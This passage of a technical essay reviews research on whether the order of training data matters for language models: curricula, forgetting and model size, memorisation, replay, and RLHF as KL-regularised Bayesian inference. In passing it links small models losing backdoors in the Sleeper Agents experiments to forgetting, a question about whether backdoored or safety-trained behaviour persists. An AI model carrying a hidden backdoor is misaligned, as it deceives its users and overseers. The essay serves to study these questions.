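| Model and number of weights | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Easy and hard evenly mixed | Easy to hard in both passes |
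|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +1.74 | +0.79 | +0.65 | +0.21 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | +4.34 | +0.66 | +0.98 | +0.96 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +1.60 | −0.59 | −0.01 | −6.52 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +1.69 | −0.49 | −1.04 | −8.02 |

Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 points from their method, but some of that could be noise. They also tested an evenly mixed order, in which every 1% of the data contains both easy and hard examples. This is close to random shuffling, yet its scores differ from the random baseline by up to a point in either direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Compared with those differences, three of the four gains are modest, and only the one for Gemma clearly stands out. The researchers averaged two tests of each model but did not report the spread over repeated training runs. One of the tests, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so a single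 problem changes its score by 0.6 points.

The losses in the last column are harder to attribute to noise. Sorting the data in both passes differs from the recommended method only in the order of the second pass. For the largest model, this change lowered the average score from 50.7 to 41.0 and the HumanEval score from 68.9% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues suspect overfitting to parts of the data. Ending on a long run of hard examples may also have acted like a final block, pulling the model towards whatever those examples have in common.

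They also tested the method in continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on new text, here 2 billion tokens of mostly code. The method raised the average score of the 1-billion-weight Llama model by 1.4 points, while the other orders changed it by less than half a point. The paper describes the learning rate schedule as "constant learning rate decay", so it is unclear how much smaller the steps were for the last examples.

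### Comparing the sizes

The smallest effects come from random reshuffling, as in Sweeney's comparison of two data mixtures. Deliberate rearrangement can do much more. These are the gaps between orders in the experiments above, in percentage points:

| What the researchers rearranged | Study | Gap between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Examples by difficulty, in the first of two passes | Hu and colleagues | 1.6 to 4.3 |
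| Examples by difficulty, in the second pass | Hu and colleagues | 1.5 to 9.7 |
| Two types of instruction data | Siboni and Rostami | None detected to 9.6 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness preferences | Lin and colleagues | 4.6 for harmlessness, 9.3 for helpfulness |
| Safety and capability tasks | Ung and colleagues | 0.1 to 46.6 for safety, 0.3 to 17.9 for capability |

The rows use different tests, so their point changes aren't directly comparable. Still, the ranges overlap enough to show that the size of the rearranged unit doesn't by itself determine how large the effect is. Sorting single examples changed one model's score by almost ten points, while swapping whole blocks of safe replies and five-choice questions barely changed the safety score. The similarity of consecutive data probably matters more. A random shuffle keeps any short stretch of training similar to the rest, whereas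 sorting and blocking both let one kind of example dominate for many steps.

Changing the order of the data can affect accuracy nearly as much as changing the data itself. When Siboni and Rostami removed critiques and two kinds of multiple-choice question from a shuffled mixture, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multi-hop questions rose by 10.6 points. Putting the critiques first instead of last in the two-block experiment raised it by 9.6 points.

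There is less evidence about the order of subjects in reinforcement learning, and the Olmo 3 finding mentioned earlier is preliminary. Siboni and Rostami cite several 2026 papers in which reinforcement learning on one subject made a model worse at others. This interference makes an order effect likely, but measuring it would require training on the same subjects in more than one order.

### A trace of order inside the model

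Order can also affect a model in ways that none of these tests would detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on six datasets about different people, one after another, and found a trace of the order in its activations. They had replaced every name with a random string so that the model could not use prior knowledge. They also trained the classifier that detected the trace on some of the people and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising names.

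When they averaged the activations for each dataset and plotted the six averages along a suitable direction, the points fell in the order of training. The direction was roughly the same in separate runs with different data. Training on one of the earlier datasets again moved its point to the most recent end, so the trace reflects the latest exposure more than the first. Recency explains only part of the trace, though, because giving one dataset 15 passes instead of 5 pushed its point further in the same direction, and some of the trace survived the later mixed training, when every dataset was equally recent.

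The researchers suggest that the model's distinction between the two groups of people survived the mixed training because it didn't affect the loss, so gradient descent didn't remove it.

The trace may not affect the model's behaviour, because a classifier can find information in a model's activations that the rest of the network never uses. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use the trace. After they fine-tuned it to answer questions about which stage a person came from, it was right about 80% of the time for people who had not appeared in that extra training. This result doesn't show that the model used the trace before the extra training.

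A better test of behaviour would be to alter the activations along the direction that records order and check whether the model's ordinary answers change. If they did, the model might treat facts from a late fine-tuning stage differently from facts it learned earlier, which would matter to anyone trying to correct its beliefs by further training. Otherwise, the trace would still be an effect of order, but it wouldn't affect users.

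## Forgetting and model size

Another participant in the 2024 thread thought order matters mainly for small models. They expected that training a small model on a lot of poorly shuffled data would eventually cause catastrophic forgetting, especially with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

If this is right, it would help explain why the smallest models in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments lost their backdoors. It would also make small networks a poor guide to how much order matters in a large chatbot. Later experiments support part of the claim but suggest the important quantity is how much room a model has left for new data, which depends on more than its number of weights.

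### Why a small model might forget more

The simplest explanation is limited capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can hold at most 3 megabytes. Once training has filled that space, the model can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

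*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network with room for a fixed number of features. A feature's utility is the share of training examples that come from its task, multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. The best network keeps the features with the highest utility.

Suppose 95% of examples come from a common task whose features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Their utilities are about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The other 5% come from a rare task with a single feature of importance 1, so its utility is 0.05. A network with room for four features keeps only common ones, although it could easily represent the rare one. A network with room for five keeps the rare feature too. In the smaller network, each batch from the rare task moves the weights towards the rare feature, and the common batches that follow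 reverse the change.

The next explanation is that tasks overlap less in larger networks. Two tasks interfere when they use the same weights, as in the three-weight example, and a larger network has more room to keep them apart. Two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, but in 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.01. The directions a network uses aren't random, however, so this only shows that low overlap is possible. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) measured the overlap between the internal representations of different kinds of image. In one network, the average overlap was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it. Larger pretrained networks had less overlap, but networks trained from scratch showed no clear trend with size.

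Weight decay could also erase old learning. It adds a term to the gradient step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

where λ sets the strength of the decay. If later data no longer use a weight, its gradient is zero and only the shrinking remains. After n steps, the weight has fallen to about e^(−ηλn) of its original size. With λ at 0.1 and the peak learning rate from Olmo 3's pretraining, 0.0003, it halves about every 23,000 steps, and that pretraining lasts 1.4 million steps. At a typical fine-tuning rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps shrink it by only 1%. Weight decay could therefore remove something that a model learned early in pretraining and never used again, but it's unlikely to remove much during a short fine-tuning stage.

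The formula doesn't include model size, but smaller models usually train at higher learning rates. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of open models on the same data in the same order. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, and 0.00012 for the largest, which has 12 billion. For the same λ, an unused weight would shrink about eight times faster in the smallest model than in the largest.

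### Experiments that vary size and order together

Huang and colleagues tested whether the spacing of training data affects small networks more than large ones. They withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps, then presented it in a batch large enough to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something about the task each time it appeared but forgot it before the next time. Wide networks retained more and built on it. This order effect shrinks with size, as the claim predicts, though the experiment used a simplified network that learned linear tasks. The team also added new tasks to the pretraining of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and their gradients for different tasks interfered less with each other.

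Early data can also make later data harder to learn. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) first trained some image classifiers on correctly labelled images and others on randomly labelled ones, then trained both groups mostly on correct labels for four times as long. Wide networks that had started with random labels almost caught up with those that had started with correct ones. Narrow networks remained less accurate, even though they had largely forgotten the random labels.

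Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Some models spent the first half of training on English, and others spent it on something else, such as computer code or Finnish. In the second half, three-quarters of the steps used English. At every size, the models that started with something else finished with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng did not use weight decay, so weight decay isn't necessary for this kind of sensitivity to order.

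English made up 87.5% of training for one group and 37.5% for the other, so the experiment didn't test order alone. Harwani and Zheng considered each half long enough for the models to converge, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also gave larger models more data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra weights from that of extra data.

They found that replacing 30% of the ordinary steps with English throughout the run reduced the loss on English and on the two kinds of data combined. This brings training closer to a shuffle, but it also raises the share of English to about 56%, so timing may not explain all of the improvement.

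The fine-tuning experiments in the previous section provide no evidence that larger models are less sensitive to order. The gap Siboni and Rostami found between training on definitions last and training on critiques last did not shrink with model size, and the largest of Hu and colleagues' models lost the most from sorting in both passes. The claim may hold between models with millions of weights and models with billions, but these results don't support it for models with 1 to 8 billion.

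### Passages that models memorise in pretraining

In the 2024 thread, the case that models retain early data rested on a study of memorisation in the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly.

Biderman and colleagues expected a language model to memorise more of the text it saw late in training. Instead, the number of memorised sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if memorised sequences occurred at random and at a constant rate. They concluded that training order has little influence on memorisation.

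Later studies of the Pythia models complicate this. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that when the learning rate is high, a model memorises more of a text at first but retains less of it. The reverse holds towards the end of training, when the rate is low. These two effects could roughly cancel, producing an even spread. A small drift over time would also be hard to see in the overall distribution of batch counts.

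Memorised passages may also be unusually easy to retain. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a Pythia model could predict more than 80% of the text in such passages after 10,000 of its 143,000 training steps, almost twice the figure for comparison passages. One likely reason is that some of this text is repetitive or appears in many documents. If a passage from early in training appears again, the later copies act as replay.

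The other study in the thread seemed to show the opposite. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, inserted a batch of random token sequences into the training of a model with 110 million weights. Each sequence appeared between 1 and 100 times in the batch. To measure what the model remembered, they ranked each inserted sequence among similar ones that it might have seen instead, from most to least probable according to the model:

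exposure = log₂(number of candidates ÷ rank of the true sequence)

An exposure of 1 puts the true sequence in the middle of the ranking, which is no better than guessing. In this model, exposure reached about 2, the edge of the top quarter, and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps. The model forgot the sequences, but it had not learned them well to begin with. A speech-recognition model in the same study had learned its inserted examples much better, with an exposure of 14. This fell to 5.6 over 10,000 steps, making the examples about 330 times harder to guess.

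Model size may not explain the difference between the two studies. One model had about a hundred times as many weights as the other, but one study also used ordinary text and the other random tokens, and they measured memory differently. Jagielski and colleagues varied size in their image classifiers and found that it made little difference, possibly because even the smallest was large enough to memorise a lot.

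### Why remembering a passage is weak evidence about behaviour

Hardly any other text begins with the same 32 tokens as a memorised passage, so later training seldom pushes the model towards a different continuation. A behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests has to appear in response to many different inputs, and later training on similar inputs can weaken it. The memorisation results also cover only text that a model learns word for word, which may be the text it is least likely to forget.

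Another experiment by Biderman and colleagues shows how much late data can change a tendency. They took four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and repeated the last 7% of their training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They then tested which pronouns the models matched with occupations. All four models gave fewer stereotyped answers than before, and the largest switched from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. The researchers thought the effect grew with size, whereas the claim about small models would suggest the reverse.

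In this family of models, the last 7% of training could reverse a tendency formed earlier, even though the memorised passages were spread evenly through training. This shows that a model's memory for passages is a poor guide to how stable its other behaviour is. The experiment doesn't measure an order effect, because the altered text conflicted with the earlier text and no model received it early.

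### Do larger models forget less?

Ramasesh and colleagues reported that larger pretrained image classifiers forgot much less than smaller ones. They pretrained the classifiers on about 14 million images, trained them to distinguish five kinds of object, and then trained them on five more. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Size brought no clear benefit without pretraining. Their experiments on language models were only preliminary, and the improvement with size did not follow the same pattern.

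Luo and colleagues (2023) appear to have found the opposite in language models. According to *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024), forgetting in their experiments became more severe as model size increased from 1 to 7 billion weights. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result in the same way. But *RL's Razor* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that forgetting decreases with size, so later researchers disagree even about the direction of the result.

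Differences in the models' initial scores could produce a conflict like this, because which model shows more forgetting can depend on the measure. Suppose a large model's score on a four-choice test falls from 70% to 55%, and a small model's falls from 35% to 28%. The large model has lost more points, 15 compared with 7. But guessing would score 25%, so the large model has lost a third of its advantage over guessing, while the small one has lost 70%.

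The learning rate could matter too. Larger models usually train at lower rates, as in the Pythia family, so a study that fine-tunes every size at the same rate may use an unusually high rate for its largest models.

A fair comparison must also account for how well each model learned the new task, since a model that learns nothing new is likely to forget little. *RL's Razor* compared performance on old and new tasks across several model sizes. Larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off under supervised fine-tuning was the same at every size. Models lost much of their earlier performance in order to do well on science questions.

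Much of the apparent benefit of size may come from larger models receiving less new data per weight. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), fine-tuning increased the loss on earlier text by up to 3.1 for a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but by only 0.10 for one with 12 billion. The first increase divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 22, while the second lowers it by about 10%. But for the same amount of new text, the larger model receives 1/75 as many tokens per weight. Large models forgot more when the researchers trained them for longer, and the researchers concluded that scale had delayed forgetting rather than prevented it. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) similarly reports that in one earlier study, longer training eliminated the benefit of size.

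Forgetting seems to be limited at the amounts of training that developers actually use. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after a training stage. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly afterwards, because an average score can stay the same while a model loses some facts and gains others. They also corrected for guessing, because a model that guessed both times on two-option questions would appear to forget 25% of the answers without having known any.

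Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, affecting at most about 20% of questions. Models forgot the most in culture and general knowledge, and larger models generally forgot less. Extensive further training on reasoning had mixed effects on instruction-tuned models, and no single factor explained the results.

Some of this forgetting was a failure to answer in the right format. For example, one coding model answered a question about an American president and then added code. The study also compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it shows how much forgetting ordinary post-training causes but not how a different training order would have changed it.

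### Spare capacity, learning rate and replay

Marek and colleagues tested directly whether a model needs spare capacity to learn without forgetting. They pretrained small models on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the pretraining data. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. With a strong penalty, the smallest models and those with the longest pretraining failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

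Capacity therefore sets a lower limit on forgetting. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less. This supports the claim from the 2024 thread, but also shows that training length matters. Olmo 3's smaller model saw about 850 tokens per weight in pretraining, between the two extremes. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in image classifiers, perhaps because their models still had spare capacity.

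Even a model with spare capacity can forget if its fine-tuning updates are too large. Marek and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning learning rates reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns, but a rate ten times lower needed about ten times as many steps to reach the same result. A higher rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting. They cite evidence that high rates lead to flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly as the weights move. That would fit the link Ung and colleagues reported between curvature and forgetting.

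Replay avoids much of this trade-off. The training program adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + r × loss on old data

where r sets how strongly the old data count. For the second term, the researchers could use the ordinary next-token loss or the penalty for changed predictions. When they trained a model with 2 million weights on four simple tasks in turn, such as addition and sorting digits, it lost the earlier tasks completely. Before each new task, they then had the model generate examples of the old ones and mixed these into the training. The forgetting disappeared.

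The same approach worked for a model with 205 million weights, trained first on web text and then on mathematics. Self-generated text protected its earlier abilities about as well as real pretraining data did. Across the experiments, replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did, and it allowed fine-tuning at high learning rates without the usual damage.

Replaying a little real pretraining data can also reduce forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that fine-tuning could erase up to 80% of the progress small models had made in pretraining, and that using pretraining text for even 1% of the fine-tuning data reduced this forgetting. Replay makes training in stages more like training on shuffled data, because the model sees old and new data together. It should therefore make order matter less, provided the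 model has enough capacity for both.

Most of the models in Marek and colleagues' experiments had 46 million weights or fewer, and most learned only one new task. Their largest test used a Llama chat model with a billion weights, which they fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To generate replay data, they gave the model only the marker that begins a text, with no chat template. It wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. This gives better evidence than the repeated-letter trick did that a chat model can still produce ordinary text without its usual format, because the researchers knew which model they were using.

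Penalising changes in the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from Olmo 3's pretraining data worked equally well with the same penalty, but training on it with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss made the model learn a new body of text instead of preserving what it already knew. They did not test whether the model still refused dangerous requests, and replaying text without the chat format might do less to protect behaviour that depends on that format.

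## Whether RLHF can be described as data at all

The argument that fine-tuning is a matter of data order treats every stage as a set of examples that could have gone elsewhere in training, just as a developer can move a web page from the end to the beginning without changing the page. The policy update in RLHF doesn't fit that description well. It has prompts and a reward model but no fixed list of replies, and three of its features make it hard to move to another point in training.

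During RLHF, the model trains on replies it writes itself, which are called on-policy data. Moving RLHF to a different point in training would therefore change the examples.

The update also makes some replies less probable. Most methods weight each reply y by its advantage A(y), which is positive if the reply scored better than the model's average for that prompt and negative if it scored worse:

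change in weights ∝ A(y) × ∇ ln π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the reply, and ∇ ln π(y) is the direction in the weights that raises it fastest. When the advantage is positive, the step is the same as training on the reply as an ordinary example. When the advantage is negative, there is no good equivalent. A developer could store the bad reply with a weight of −1, but its loss would then be ln π(y), which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. This is largely not a problem when the model writes its own replies during training, because it soon stops producing the bad reply and training no longer pushes its probability down. *RL's Razor* reports that training directly on stored good and bad replies was unstable.

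Finally, the penalty for diverging from the starting model depends on a reference copy, usually made at the start of the RLHF stage. That copy reflects all earlier training, so moving the stage would change the penalty too.

### The objective and its optimum

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference, then

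KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over every possible reply y to a prompt. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as π favours replies that π₀ considers unlikely. With r(y) for the reward, the update tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. The positive number β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving away from the reference. The best possible π follows in three steps:

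1. Define π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Solve this for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The result is J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
3. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof and notes that the result was already known in work that treats control as a form of inference.

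Suppose a base model gives a helpful reply 10% of the time, and exp(r/β) is 81 for helpful replies and 1 for all others. Helpful replies then have weight 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 and the rest have weight 0.9, so the optimal policy gives a helpful reply 8.1/9 = 90% of the time. Halving β squares the factor of 81, and doubling β reduces it to its square root, 9.

| Penalty strength | exp(r/β) for helpful replies | Helpful replies at the optimum |
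|---|---|---|
| 2β | 9 | 50% |
| β | 81 | 90% |
| β/2 | 6,561 | 99.9% |

A model that was always helpful would earn more reward than the 90% model but have a lower J, because going from 90% to 100% adds 0.44β to the expected reward and 0.54β to the divergence penalty.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. In the example, the reward has the same effect as an observation that is 81 times as probable if the reply is helpful as if it isn't. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the weights that bring the model's distribution closest to the posterior.

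This explains what the penalty is for. Without it, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if many others were nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases in translation, summarisation and dialogue where maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

On this reading, RLHF looks like data, because a reward contributes one factor to a product, as an example does for an ideal reasoner. But a web page changes the probability of hypotheses about how text works, whereas a reward changes the probability of replies that the model can already write. If the prior probability of a helpful reply were one in a million, as it might be early in pretraining, a factor of 81 would raise it to only about 81 in a million. The Bayesian reading therefore doesn't imply that RLHF and pretraining could be done in either order.

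Real training may also stop well short of the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model reaches a chosen KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

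### Two rewards in two orders

At the exact optimum, the choice of reference decides whether the order of two reward stages matters. If each stage takes the previous model as its reference, the result after both is

π₂(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁) exp(r₂(y)/β₂)

The two factors multiply, so swapping the stages doesn't change the result. If both stages instead use the original base model as their reference, the second optimum is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r₂(y)/β₂). This formula doesn't include the first reward, so the second stage erases the effect of the first.

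For example, suppose a second reward applies a factor of 9 to concise replies. Suppose also that the base model is concise 10% of the time, whether or not its reply is helpful.

| Reference model and order | Helpful | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before either stage | 10% | 10% |
| Previous model as reference, either order | 90% | 50% |
| Original base as reference, conciseness last | 10% | 50% |
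| Original base as reference, helpfulness last | 90% | 10% |

A developer who wants to keep the original reference can avoid the loss by adding the two rewards together in one stage.

With an updated reference, the order of the rewards makes no difference, even if they conflict. If the second reward divided the weight of helpful replies by 81, the model would return to 10% helpful replies in either order. Order does matter in supervised training to completion on contradictory answers, because the later answers replace the earlier ones.

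A similar result can hold without a penalty if the reward only marks replies as right or wrong. *RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training then converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting point, as measured by KL divergence. If the model can represent any distribution, that closest model is the original distribution with the wrong replies filtered out. Filtering by one test and then another leaves the same replies in either order. However, the proof requires a geometric property that neural networks generally lack.

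Finite sampling can bring the order effect back. Suppose a base model includes a safety warning in 1% of its replies. A training stage that rewards brevity cuts this to one in a million, and the next stage rewards warnings. If that next stage samples 100,000 replies, there is about a 90% chance that none contains a warning, which leaves no warnings to reinforce. If the stage that rewards warnings came first, about 1,000 of 100,000 replies sampled from the base model would contain one.

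### Forgetting when a model writes its own data

Experiments can measure how much real reward training disturbs earlier learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several replies to the same prompt against one another. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested each model on the other tasks, further mathematics questions and two safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct replies written by a much larger Llama model.

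The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved.

| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
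| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The difference also appeared in ordinary chat. Before training, the Llama model beat GPT-4 in 41.6% of comparisons on a test of open-ended answers. Supervised training on arithmetic reduced this to zero, while reinforcement learning on arithmetic left it at 42.0%. The drop to zero suggests that the supervised model had started answering everything like an arithmetic problem, though the test can't confirm this.

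*RL's Razor* found the same pattern with a Qwen model of 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on six general tests, so it largely avoided the trade-off that the previous section described for supervised fine-tuning.

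Both teams then asked which feature of reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. The KL penalty was not necessary, because *RL's Razor* used none, and Chen and colleagues saw similar results after removing it, except for Llama models trained on instruction-following. *RL's Razor* also compared two methods that sampled from the current model with two that used stored replies, and one method in each pair also trained on wrong answers. The methods that sampled from the current model forgot less, whether or not they trained on wrong answers. So of the three features that make RLHF hard to treat as data, the model-written replies seem to matter most for forgetting.

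The replies don't have to be completely fresh. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on correct replies from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new replies at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on replies recorded from a reinforcement-learning run gave slightly smaller gains and only slightly more forgetting than the run itself. The recorded replies can therefore serve as an ordinary dataset, at least for a model like the one that produced them.

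*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses self-generated replay, much as Marek and colleagues did, and saves the replies in which the model is most confident. Once the replies are saved, a developer can change their position in the training order.

### Whether on-policy data are the real cause

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the strongest challenge so far in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that earlier studies used supervised settings that caused unnecessary forgetting. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to use tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but preserved 9.27 more points on earlier abilities. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the difference on the new task was about one question.

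They also reran the worst case in the table, the Llama model trained on general knowledge. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. In another experiment, a model trained on science and then on tools kept its science score when they changed only the settings for the tool stage.

This result conflicts with part of the earlier work. Chen and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times lower for supervised training on a model's own replies, but the model did not reach the same performance on the new task even with more passes. *RL's Razor* also varied the learning rate and batch size. Joshi and colleagues mainly compared supervised training with an on-policy form of self-distillation, which was less sensitive to the settings but could also cause severe forgetting. Tuning clearly explains some of the reported difference,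 but how much is unclear.

Another possibility is that forgetting depends on how far the replies are from what the model would already say, whoever wrote them. *RL's Razor* tested this on a small network that had learned to label digits and items of clothing. The paper's experiment fine-tuned the network to label digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a label for an even one. When the training labels were the correct ones closest to the network's existing predictions, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

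The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment, and for 71% in the language models. But Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost equally by another measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) again found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, but also slower learning of the new task, and questions whether divergence alone explains the difference.

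Several papers examine what makes outside data harmful. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the training answer. Ignoring those tokens during supervised training nearly eliminated forgetting, which fits the earlier evidence about conflicting data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model when both were trained on demonstrations from another Qwen model. The supervised Qwen model also beat the reinforcement-learning models on one difficult science test.

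Training on correct answers can still cause forgetting if their style is unfamiliar to the model. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, give the example of answering 2 + 2 with "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". Supervised training teaches the model which form the teacher prefers, whereas training with a reward for correctness rewards all three equally. They proved that, in a simplified classifier, learning the teacher's preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on an earlier task. Under the same conditions, reward training preserves perfect accuracy, but only if the model starts with no preference among the forms, whereas a real chatbot would already have one.

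Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model with a single cluster of outputs had to move that cluster to a new target, and reinforcement learning lost more of the old behaviour than supervised training did. It did better when the model had separate clusters for old and new behaviour, but even then it began to forget as the target moved further away. So RLHF may preserve earlier behaviour well when it selects among things a model already does, but less well when the new behaviour is very different.

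### Stored pairs and fresh pairs

DPO, the preference-tuning method in Olmo 3, lies between supervised fine-tuning and online RLHF. It raises the probability of one reply and lowers that of another, relative to a reference model, but developers can collect all the pairs of replies in advance. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the reward model and the chatbot can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact solution. In theory, then, a stored set of preferences could replace the online process.

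In practice, fresh replies worked better. The experiment used Pythia models to write summaries and GPT-4o to compare them with human ones. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt. A reward model trained on the original human preferences ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. Both versions used the same loss and settings. The table gives the results for the model with 1.4 billion weights.

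| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Wins against human summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 26.2% |
| One pass through the stored pairs | 49.7% |
| Two passes through the stored pairs | 52.2% |
| Fresh pairs from the supervised model | 56.1% |
| Stored pairs, then fresh pairs | 59.3% |

More training doesn't explain the gain, because one pass through the stored pairs took as many steps as training on fresh pairs from the supervised model. The paper instead proposes that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and training against it then narrows the search to chatbots that are good by a simple standard. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage nearly disappeared for two-word summaries, which are almost as easy to write as to judge. It also disappeared when the researchers replaced the preferences with a score for overlap with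 a hidden reference text, because that overlap is hard to judge without seeing the text.

This explanation is about how well the model performs the new task, not how much it forgets, and the paper reports evidence against the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. The experiment also shows that "online" covers a range of methods. In this case, the model wrote a large batch of replies before training on them, so the fresh pairs were already a stored dataset when they affected the weights.

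### When a model shapes its own training data

A reader commenting on Hebbar and Hubinger's 2022 essay predicted that safety-relevant path dependence would come mainly from a model influencing its own training data. The reader argued that this should happen by default in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary next-token training, where the text is the same whatever the model does.

Even an order-blind learner can become path dependent this way. Such a learner might have two equally good ways of answering, formal and casual, and start with a tally of one for each. It chooses between them in proportion to the tallies, and each choice adds one to that style's tally. If the first reply is formal, the chance that the next is formal rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After many replies, the share of formal replies is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so two identical learners can end up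 with opposite habits.

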